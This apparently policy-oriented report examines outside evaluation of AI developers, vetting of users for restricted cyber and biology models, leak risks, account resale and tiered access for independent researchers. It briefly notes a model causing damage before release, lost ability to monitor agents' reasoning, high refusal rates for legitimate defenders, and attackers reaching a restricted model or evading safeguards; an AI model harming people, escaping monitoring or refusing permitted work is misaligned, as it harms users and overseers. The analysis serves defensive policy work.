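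OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help with monitoring and debugging during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can get source code, training data and earlier versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Outside testers usually had much less access before.

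OpenAI's outside assessors still see much less than an employee can. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to speak to employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of assessors, but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

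OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The pilots may be a first step, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, but as of November OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Limited time restricts what evaluators can learn, even when a company cooperates. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but here it quotes the investigators'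 report.

### Control over what evaluators publish

Access needs to include the freedom to publish, because an evaluator who finds a serious problem and can't report it helps the developer but gives the public no assurance. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could take it into account.

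Transluce faces a narrower restriction, but in an important area. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. Outsiders can't test these models independently, and the Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do damage before its release. So the public will learn only about the models that are easiest for others to check.

Apollo Research can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that only its staff can supply.

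Evaluators can face informal pressure as well as contractual limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organisation's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement calls, including how readily it objected to redactions. It also acknowledges that METR sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim, and that some supporting details were left out of the public version without a note. Few evaluators are this candid, and others who depend on a company's goodwill probably face the same pressure.

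### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who will speak to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The company said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work that involved an external evaluator, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

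The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. In an open letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

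OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October. Their statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rule it says they broke. Employers often have good reasons to keep such details private, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing work the company had asked them to do.

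Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure what is safe to tell an assessor, and may say very little. OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell approved assessors, which it could do without discussing the three cases.

### Reasons for confidentiality and partial remedies

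Developers have sound reasons to keep some information confidential. A report on weaknesses in a monitoring system could help someone evade it, training methods are valuable to competitors, and companies owe their customers confidentiality. But a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A company that removes such information may be protecting a trade secret, hiding a problem, or both.

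Delayed publication, which Midnight Blue used for the TETRA flaws, works well when the developer can repair the problem. But the delay needs a fixed end, because a developer that decides when the repair is complete can postpone publication indefinitely. OpenAI aimed to let researchers publish security reports within 90 days, but they still had to wait for its permission.

Explaining redactions lets readers see that something is missing and why. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes further by letting METR publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Transluce will report which of its access requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. These disclosures can't replace the missing evidence, but readers can use them to judge which conclusions to trust less.

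A second cleared reviewer can read the hidden evidence and state publicly whether it supports the published conclusion. This is most useful if the reviewer had no part in the original work and the developer can't block an unfavourable verdict. METR does something similar when it reviews sections of Anthropic's risk reports. Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it belongs to the organisation under examination. A second reviewer should also state which claims they checked, since the Clipper reviewers' published verdict left out the part that failed.

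## How much misuse does vetting prevent?

No company that vets the users of its AI models appears to have published how many vetted users it has caught misusing a model, suspended or removed. Anthropic does not say how often it has withdrawn access to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for its cybersecurity tiers, describes the checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Without counts, outsiders can't calculate how much misuse the checks prevent.

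The nearest substitute is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state hackers, criminals and spyware vendors, and they used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation (secretly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival).

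This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about vetting. The public couldn't use Mythos, so few people were in a position to misuse it. Fable was open to the public but new in June, and it had stricter safeguards than the older models. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, and could choose only from misuse it had noticed. Someone who got through vetting to do harm would know that Anthropic keeps usage data, and would probably try to make their use look ordinary.

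A company could learn more by sending test impostors through its own review and counting how many get in. No company seems to have published the results of such a test.

### An illustration of screening

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. Reviewers refuse 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and 2 per cent of the honest ones. They therefore turn away 9 malicious applicants and about 200 honest ones, and admit 1 malicious applicant. A count of the misuse that vetting prevents would need real figures for each of these.

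| | Admitted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Honest | about 9,790 | about 200 | 9,990 |

The review reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,800. But roughly 96 per cent of the people it turns away are honest, because honest applicants far outnumber malicious ones. A refusal is therefore very poor evidence that someone is dangerous. If companies pooled their refusals into a shared blacklist, most of the people on it would be honest.

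Reviewers in this example turn away about 22 honest applicants for each malicious one. Whether that is a good trade depends on the material. If a tool helps with routine security tests, the good that 22 researchers would have done with it might outweigh the harm from one petty criminal. If it could help someone start a pandemic, almost anyone would accept the trade.

Refusing 90 per cent of malicious applicants could prevent much less than 90 per cent of the harm. In the illustration, all ten are equally dangerous and equally easy to spot, but the one who gets in is likely to be the best prepared and may be capable of more harm than the other nine together.

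It also assumes that everyone applies once, although Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success and the ten malicious applicants each tried five times, each would have a 41 per cent chance of getting in, so about four would succeed. The attempts wouldn't be independent, since reviewers can compare a new application with the old one and the applicant learns from each refusal.

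The table makes vetting look less effective than it is because it omits deterrence and monitoring. Some malicious people never apply because they don't want to show a passport. Monitoring can also catch malicious users after they are admitted. If it stopped half of them before they did any harm, reviewers could refuse 80 per cent of malicious applicants instead of 90 per cent, and still only one would succeed. Reviewers could then be more lenient with honest applicants who have little paperwork.

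Finally, the table covers only people who apply, so it misses anyone who uses a colleague's account, as happened with UK Biobank's data.

### An illustration of leaks

A second invented example shows how the risk of a leak grows with the number of people or organisations that hold the material. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and that the holders' risks are independent. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 5 per cent for 50 holders and 63 per cent for 1,000. Over five years, it rises to about 22 per cent for 50 holders and more than 99 per cent for 1,000.

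The result depends heavily on whether a holder is an organisation or a person. David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 or so companies Anthropic had admitted (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If 50 organisations each give access to 20 people, and the 0.1 per cent risk applies to each person, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 5 to 63 per cent.

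Holders also differ in how careful they are. One holder with a 5 per cent yearly chance of leaking adds about as much risk as 50 careful holders with a 0.1 per cent chance each. A scheme can therefore reduce risk more by finding its least careful holder and improving their security than by refusing dozens of careful applicants.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that leaks are independent, because holders often share suppliers, software and login systems. Anthropic describes a criminal group that found an attack method that worked on one AI vendor, then tried it on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If the 50 careful holders all rely on the same contractor, which has its own 2 per cent chance of a leak, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises from about 5 per cent to nearly 7.

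Correlation also affects how many holders fail together. If it were perfect, 1,000 holders would either all leak or all stay secure, and the yearly chance of any leak would be only 0.1 per cent. That would be better for the owner of a secret text, since one leak makes it public, but much worse for a company that had to deal with 1,000 stolen logins at once.

The calculation leaves out how long a leak lasts, which matters for a stolen login because the developer can cancel it. If each of 1,000 holders has a 0.1 per cent risk a year, an average of one login will leak each year. If the developer takes a month to notice, the thief has thirty times as long to use the model as when monitoring catches the leak within a day. Detection can be slow, as with one politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

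### How vetting fails

A check on applicants can fail because the identity is false, or because someone else takes over the account after a real person has been verified. Anthropic's report describes a group that created verified accounts in bulk on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and hijacked accounts that real people had just verified with their own documents.

False identities also weaken the threat of a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Anthropic's models in countries the company doesn't serve. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new names. Those were ordinary subscriptions, though, and an approved account should be harder to replace because getting one requires an identity check.

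Other people pass vetting with a real identity and real credentials, then misuse their access, as the FBI believed of the scientist it blamed for the anthrax letters. In security work, a hacker whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have earned legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the hacker had also broken into and extorted. A bug hunter would mention such rewards in an application, and a reviewer who checked them would find them genuine.

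A check on intentions can fail even when the applicant is sincere. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them the programme's real goal. Such a scientist could answer every question truthfully, even during a lie detector test, and still contribute to a weapon. To catch this, a gatekeeper has to look at the employer and the funder as well as the scientist.

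Even accurate vetting may not prevent misuse by someone who steals or borrows an account. Anthropic's report describes hackers who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's seven-day limit for Defense Access would have cut that to a week at most, and Anthropic doesn't allow such keys at all in the two higher tiers. A borrowed account is harder to detect, because its owner has no reason to report it.

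An approved organisation may also have a supplier with weak security. Companies hire contractors to test software, store data and run systems, and a reviewer of the company may know nothing about these contractors. Anthropic reports that criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group tried more than a dozen routes into an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed, though the group did steal working keys to other models from a vendor.

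### The Mythos incident

In April 2026 a small group used a contractor's systems to get into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Most public information about this comes from a Bloomberg report of 21 April, and Anthropic has confirmed only part of it.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the vendor's systems or affected its own core systems. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved or how far the access went. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation.

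The remaining details come from Bloomberg, as relayed by The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group belonged to a private online forum whose members look for information about unreleased models. It gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, after guessing where to find it online. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors seems to have helped. The group used the model regularly from then on, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. Its members said they were curious, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that they reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

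If this account is right, outsiders used a restricted model for two weeks, and better vetting of the partner companies would not have stopped them because they got in through a supplier. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own monitoring had detected them before Bloomberg's report.

Lindner concluded that if a random online group could get in, China must already have done so. Nothing in the public record confirms that guess. But a group that wanted to do harm would have had good reason to keep quiet, so finding one group that talked doesn't show that there were no others.

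The consequences for honest users may have been larger than any direct harm. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, the White House reportedly turned against its policy of giving defenders early access because people had gained unauthorised access to restricted models and could sometimes get past the guardrails of public ones. The June export controls followed, and Anthropic shut off the models for everyone because it couldn't screen users by nationality.

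### The resale of AI accounts

A black market in ordinary AI accounts is thriving. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a months-long investigation by the threat intelligence team at Okta, a company that sells login security and so benefits from concern about the problem. The investigators found sellers offering access at 70 to 90 per cent below the normal price. Some sell stolen accounts, while others open large numbers of fake accounts to collect free trial credits.

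Okta's team examined a collection of stolen data posted online in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and contained thousands of valid login sessions for major technology and AI providers, along with dozens of working keys. A thief with a live session doesn't need the password or the second login code, so multi-factor authentication protects less than many applicants' security forms suggest. One reseller accidentally revealed that it had nearly 900 active users.

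The victims often learn of the theft from their bills. A software architect received one for $25,000, and another organisation lost almost $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud. A thief who wants only a few dangerous answers from a vetted account would add very little to its bill, so the owner would be less likely to notice.

Some buyers don't get the model they pay for. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary of a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, cites a test by the German research centre CISPA in which a service that claimed to offer Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a set of medical questions, against nearly 84 per cent for the real model. The reseller had presumably substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic also found a reseller that sold "Claude" access but passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. ChinaTalk relied largely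 on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so its wider claims about the market are less certain than Okta's and Anthropic's direct findings.

Resellers have already served people who do sensitive work. The platform that Anthropic banned in May served dozens of life scientists, including virologists with links to military institutions. Anthropic began investigating after its classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm. In another case, a reseller with about a dozen customers used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how a group of viruses related to smallpox could evade immunity.

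None of these investigations found a vetted account for sale. A stolen ordinary account lets its user avoid payment and regional blocks, but not the refusals that vetting removes. An account with relaxed safeguards would presumably sell for more, which gives thieves a reason to look for one and dishonest members a reason to sell theirs. It is safest to assume that vetted accounts will also be stolen and sold unless their keys expire quickly and somebody watches for unusual use.

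### Refused users and their alternatives

Refusing a malicious applicant prevents misuse only if the applicant can't get similar help elsewhere. If six of the nine malicious people refused in the screening example could do the same work with another model, the review would have stopped only three. The honest people it refused could use that model too, so they would lose less.

Attackers do switch to other models when safeguards stop them. Anthropic says that staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity capabilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought these had weaker protection. The virologists' platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. One company's strict review may therefore protect the public no better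 than the review at the most lenient comparable service.

Open-weight models are a more lasting alternative because nobody can ban their users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two of the strongest, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

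AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier when it was released, so the headline range understates DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

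The open models were also cheaper. A full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this inference, because its comparison covers only earlier closed models and Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps AISI had measured. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, while Kimi K3 scored far lower and couldn't complete the hardest stages. The post on Schneier's blog had called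 Kimi K3 a rival to the leading American models, which may be true of its general ability but not of this skill.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't translate directly to real attacks. The lag measures only how long an open model takes to catch up. Protection could end sooner if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards or someone steals the parameters.

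AISI tested only cyber skills and says its result can't be applied to other skills. For biology, the best recent evidence is a 2026 RAND study that tested several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, says the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy enough for many capable people. If so, refusing someone access to a hosted model delays them very little when an open model can answer the same questions. Restriction could still matter for abilities that no open model has yet, and Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

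Developers may not notice when an open model crosses a capability threshold. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four standards the paper proposes, and most met none. A gatekeeper could therefore keep refusing people access to an ability that anyone can already get by downloading an open model.

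### What a few months can buy

For software, even a short delay can be useful because defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. By 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Mozilla said it had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Once users install the update, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't exploit those flaws. For this reason, AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time.

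The lead helps only defenders who have access. A two-week review takes about an eighth of a four-month lead, and a wrongful refusal may take all of it. Homeland Security Newswire therefore argues that companies should give the tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious people get them too. The argument is strong for software that makers can update in days, but weaker for equipment that owners can't quickly replace, such as the TETRA radios.

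Defenses against biological threats can't be deployed as quickly as a software update. Even the Covid-19 vaccines, among the fastest ever developed, took most of a year to reach the public, and scientists couldn't start until they had the virus's genetic sequence. Chikungunya has circulated for decades and still has no licensed treatment. Governments can prepare for unknown diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving early detection and storing protective equipment, but these measures require laws, factories and trained staff. A delay of 4 to 7 months would give governments time for only a small part of that work.

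A restriction on dangerous biology therefore needs to last much longer than one on software flaws, or to work alongside other barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining materials and mastering laboratory work. Guerra thinks that safeguards on models might stop someone acting alone but wouldn't slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Against a state, she puts more hope in detecting an attack early and identifying who was responsible.

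## How can a researcher without an institution qualify?

Most of the people a vetting scheme turns away are honest, and researchers without an employer are especially likely to be turned away because they have less evidence to show. Having an employer usually means that someone knows the applicant, the work happens in a reasonably secure place, a committee has looked at the plan, and somebody can pay if things go wrong, though it is little evidence of the applicant's character. An independent researcher has to provide each of these four assurances some other way.

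### What an employer supplies

Gatekeepers rely heavily on employers to know their own staff. Anthropic asks each organisation to apply to its Cyber Verification Program once, and the organisation's administrators then choose which employees get a place. This leaves part of the vetting to people who see the employees at work. Someone who works alone may have clients, editors or co-authors, but they have usually seen the researcher's finished work, not how the researcher handles secrets.

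A secure workplace is easier to replace, at least in part. OpenAI now requires individuals in Daybreak to have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that helps prove who is logging in. It also turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message. These measures protect the login but not the researcher's computer, which will probably hold notes on unpatched flaws. Most people working at home have no staff to notice an intruder, as a company might.

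An ethics committee asks whether a study could hurt people who never agreed to take part. This concern is much greater for a test on a hospital's network than for one on purpose-built software. In the United States, commercial boards review medical studies for a fee, so ethics review does not have to come from an employer. However, a board that usually reviews drug trials would need new expertise to judge an exploit.

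Liability is the hardest part of an institution's role to replace. An individual can sign a contract and be punished for breaking the rules. Sworn researchers at US data centres, for example, can be sent to prison. But few individuals could pay for the damage from a large accident, and a developer may find it hard to enforce a contract against someone abroad. An institution also has more to lose than an individual, since a ban can cover the whole organisation, as UK Biobank's bans on hospitals have.

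| What an employer supplies | What an individual can offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the applicant | Referees, a sponsor, published work | Daily observation |
| A secure workplace | A hardware key, or work on the holder's machines | Staff who watch for intruders |
| Ethics review | An outside panel | A panel that knows the subject |
| A body to hold liable | Personal liability, insurance | Enough money, and a court that can reach the person |

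### The loss of access in August 2026

OpenAI's plan included individuals from early on. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company intended to admit "thousands" of individual defenders and "hundreds" of teams. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

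On 19 August, researchers with individual approval found they had lost access to Daybreak Blue, the tier open to them. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had gained access on 11 August, and another had used it for a single day. Several said they had received no warning. OpenAI replied there that a "technical issue" had ended access for a limited set of users, who would have to verify their identity again.

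OpenAI gives a slightly different account on a help page from the same month. It says that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts, and it apologises for its error. It doesn't say what the fault was, but the wording suggests that it may have let people bypass a required check, in which case OpenAI removed their access deliberately as a precaution.

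Verifying again didn't always work. Some users reported that the process wouldn't start, and others that it rejected them and then locked them out after three attempts. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a user who had used the tier for more than a month, reapplied on the advice of OpenAI's support staff, and was told the account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. These are users' own reports, and people who got back in without trouble had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how often the process failed.

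It is also unclear who lost access. Blasting News' *OpenAI revoca l'accesso al programma cyber* (2026), an Italian report, says the decision particularly surprised participants outside the United States and Europe. OpenAI's statement gives no locations, and the users in the forum thread don't say where they live. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so a possible explanation for the pattern Blasting News describes is that OpenAI was correcting a fault that had admitted people from unsupported regions.

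In August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for verification, according to its help page. By November, it allowed another attempt where the process offered one, but Support still couldn't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Organisations join through a separate process, and many have an account team at OpenAI, so an employer can also give a researcher someone to contact when the system makes a mistake.

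### Leaving for open models

Researchers who have access complain about refusals too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. Switching to another company's hosted model may not help much. AppSec Santa notes that just two weeks after Anthropic launched its verification programme, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders.

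Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French report from July, says that security researchers are leaving locked-down American models for open ones, including Chinese models, which they can adapt and run on their own computers. The report is evidence that this happens but doesn't show how common it is. Open models are attractive because nobody has to approve the user and details of an unpatched flaw never leave the user's machine.

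When researchers leave, a developer can't monitor them or learn from what they find. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A strict developer may therefore push honest users towards models that have weaker safeguards and that nobody can recall.

An open model is often good enough for finding flaws in software, even if it is some months behind. But a researcher who wants to check a claim about a particular restricted model needs access to that model.

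### A tier for vetted organisations

Recent proposals for tiered access don't always specify how a researcher without an institution would qualify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts AI systems into three tiers. Anyone may use the learning tier, even anonymously. Users of the exploration tier, which is for research and development, generally have to identify themselves. Frontier systems are for "vetted organizations and purposes".

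A system gets a provisional tier for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest of the four decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a security agent belongs in tier 2 for its capability, field and use, but in tier 3 for autonomy because it can work for long periods without a human check. The whole system then goes into tier 3. This cautious rule could move many useful research tools into the tier that is hardest for individuals to enter.

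Toh and Jain also limit how widely a developer may share a system. They measure breadth of access, X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously), and require that X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B is lower for systems with greater capability, autonomy or consequences, and higher for systems that have been shown to be safer. Because all four inputs describe the system rather than the applicant, a regulator can use the formula to decide how widely to allow access, but not who should get it.

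They don't intend to exclude individuals. They require access for auditors and red-teamers in both upper tiers, and mention "vetted researchers" when they discuss the danger of concentrating capability in a few hands. But they don't explain what a researcher would have to show to qualify. They also describe accountability in the top tier as "contractual and institutional", and a person working alone can meet only the contractual part.

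### Substitutes for an employer

Companies most often accept a public record in place of an institutional affiliation. AppSec Santa's published analyses helped the newsletter's writer get approval in an afternoon, and Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the CVE catalogue from testing firms that want its middle tier. A researcher with such a credit might therefore get further by registering a company than by applying alone, even though their record would be the same. Berkowitz's *Anthropic Expands Bug Bounty Program to Strengthen AI Safety* describes how the company sought people with a proven history of finding flaws in AI systems for an invitation-only scheme to test its safeguards.

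A record is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of good intentions, as the extortionist who claimed to have earned two legitimate bug rewards shows. Requiring one also excludes beginners. In the earlier illustration, 10 of 10,000 applicants are malicious. If 60 per cent of the honest applicants and 20 per cent of the malicious ones have a credited report, a gatekeeper who admits only people with a report lets in 5,994 honest applicants and 2 malicious ones. The share of malicious users falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,000, but the gatekeeper turns away 3,996 honest people to stop 8 malicious ones, or about 500 honest people for each malicious one. A record should therefore be one way to qualify, but not the only way.

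A sponsor who shares responsibility can vouch for someone without a track record. Centuries ago, Ulisse Aldrovandi named his brother as warrantor when he applied to read forbidden books. The value of an endorsement depends on how well the sponsor knows the applicant and what the sponsor stands to lose. If sponsors lose their own access whenever an applicant misbehaves, few will vouch for anyone outside their circle, but if they lose nothing, some will sell their endorsements. A reasonable compromise is to let each sponsor support only a few people at a time, and to penalise sponsors for careless checking but not for being skilfully deceived.

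A training course mainly prevents accidents. It could have helped the researchers who posted UK Biobank data on GitHub by mistake, but people who export data to sell it already know that they are breaking the rules. A test shows whether the applicant can do the work. This helps a beginner, who can prove in an afternoon what would otherwise take years of publications. It does not protect against a malicious expert, who will pass easily and is more dangerous for being skilled. An applicant could also have an AI model answer a written test, so the examiner should watch the applicant work and ask for explanations.

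A portable credential would save researchers from proving the same facts to every developer. UK law already separates accrediting a researcher from approving each project, and the same division could work here, with one body checking the person and each developer judging the plan. However, a stolen credential could be used with every developer, and a fault like the one in August would lock researchers out of all of them at once. The credential should therefore expire quickly and list specific facts, such as "identity checked in March" or "passed the practical test", rather than a general judgment that the holder is trustworthy. It shouldn't record refusals, because that would turn it into a shared blacklist.

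A bond is money that the researcher forfeits if they misuse their access. It deters someone who cares only about money only if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from misuse. If misuse would earn $10,000 and the developer catches one case in five, the bond must be more than $50,000. Many honest researchers couldn't raise that, while a state could easily afford it. Insurance costs the researcher far less because the insurer spreads the risk, but liability insurers generally won't cover deliberate harm. Insurance is therefore useful for compensating victims of accidents, and it makes most sense for work on real systems.

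Supervised work relies least on knowing the applicant, because the holder provides the secure machines, records what happens and checks what leaves. Data centres have long worked this way, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic. Researchers can still remember what they saw, and UK Biobank's platform shows that supervision protects little if nobody checks the files people take away. But supervision suits researchers who want to measure what a model can do better than those who want to use it, since the results of measurement are mostly scores. If the targets are invented programs with planted flaws, an exploit for one of them is almost useless anywhere else.

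### One researcher, three tiers

An unaffiliated researcher might want to know whether a restricted model can break into a company's network without human help. She needs a version of the model that refuses less, permission to run it many times, and a realistic network to test it on. She doesn't need the model's parameters or a real company to attack.

The table sets out a design that would let her do this. The time limits are starting points that a pilot could adjust.

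| | Tier 1: practice | Tier 2: sealed tests | Tier 3: real software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry evidence | Verified identity, hardware key, live practical test | A Tier 1 study that the host has successfully rerun, or a credited vulnerability report and a referee | A completed Tier 2 study, a sponsor, insurance, written permission from the software's owner |
| Permitted work | Public models with fewer refusals, on practice software with known flaws | The restricted model, on invented software in a network with no outside connection | The restricted model, on one named product |
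| Supervision | Automatic logs and a spending limit | Remote sessions on the host's machines, with a check on every file that leaves | The same, with a member of staff following the work |
| Publication | Anything, without approval | Scores and methods after 30 days; the developer can ask for redactions but can't veto findings | Details once the owner has fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if that comes first |
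| Expiry | One year, renewable | Six months, renewable | End of the project |
| Appeal | Written reasons, and a second reviewer within 14 days | The same, while Tier 1 access continues | The same, while Tier 2 access continues |

A researcher without an institution would begin in Tier 1 by building her test and scoring method with a public model. The host would rerun her code to check that it produced the results she reported. This would give a reviewer direct evidence of her competence and honesty, and she wouldn't need to know anyone.

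In Tier 2 she would run the same test on the restricted model. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack cost about $85 a run with closed models. At that price, 20 runs would cost $1,700 and 60 runs $5,100. If the model failed every time, she could say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on that network was below about 14 per cent after 20 runs, or about 5 per cent after 60. A single success would contradict a claim that the model can't complete the attack.

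Lack of money could stop an independent researcher before vetting does. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes free credits for people who study safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. The application covers the team and its research topic. A capability test might qualify, but the company chooses the priorities. Credits also don't help if the model refuses the task.

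The Hugging Face attack showed that the network must be properly sealed. The host should therefore keep the machines physically separate from the internet and run the model without any login that works on other systems.

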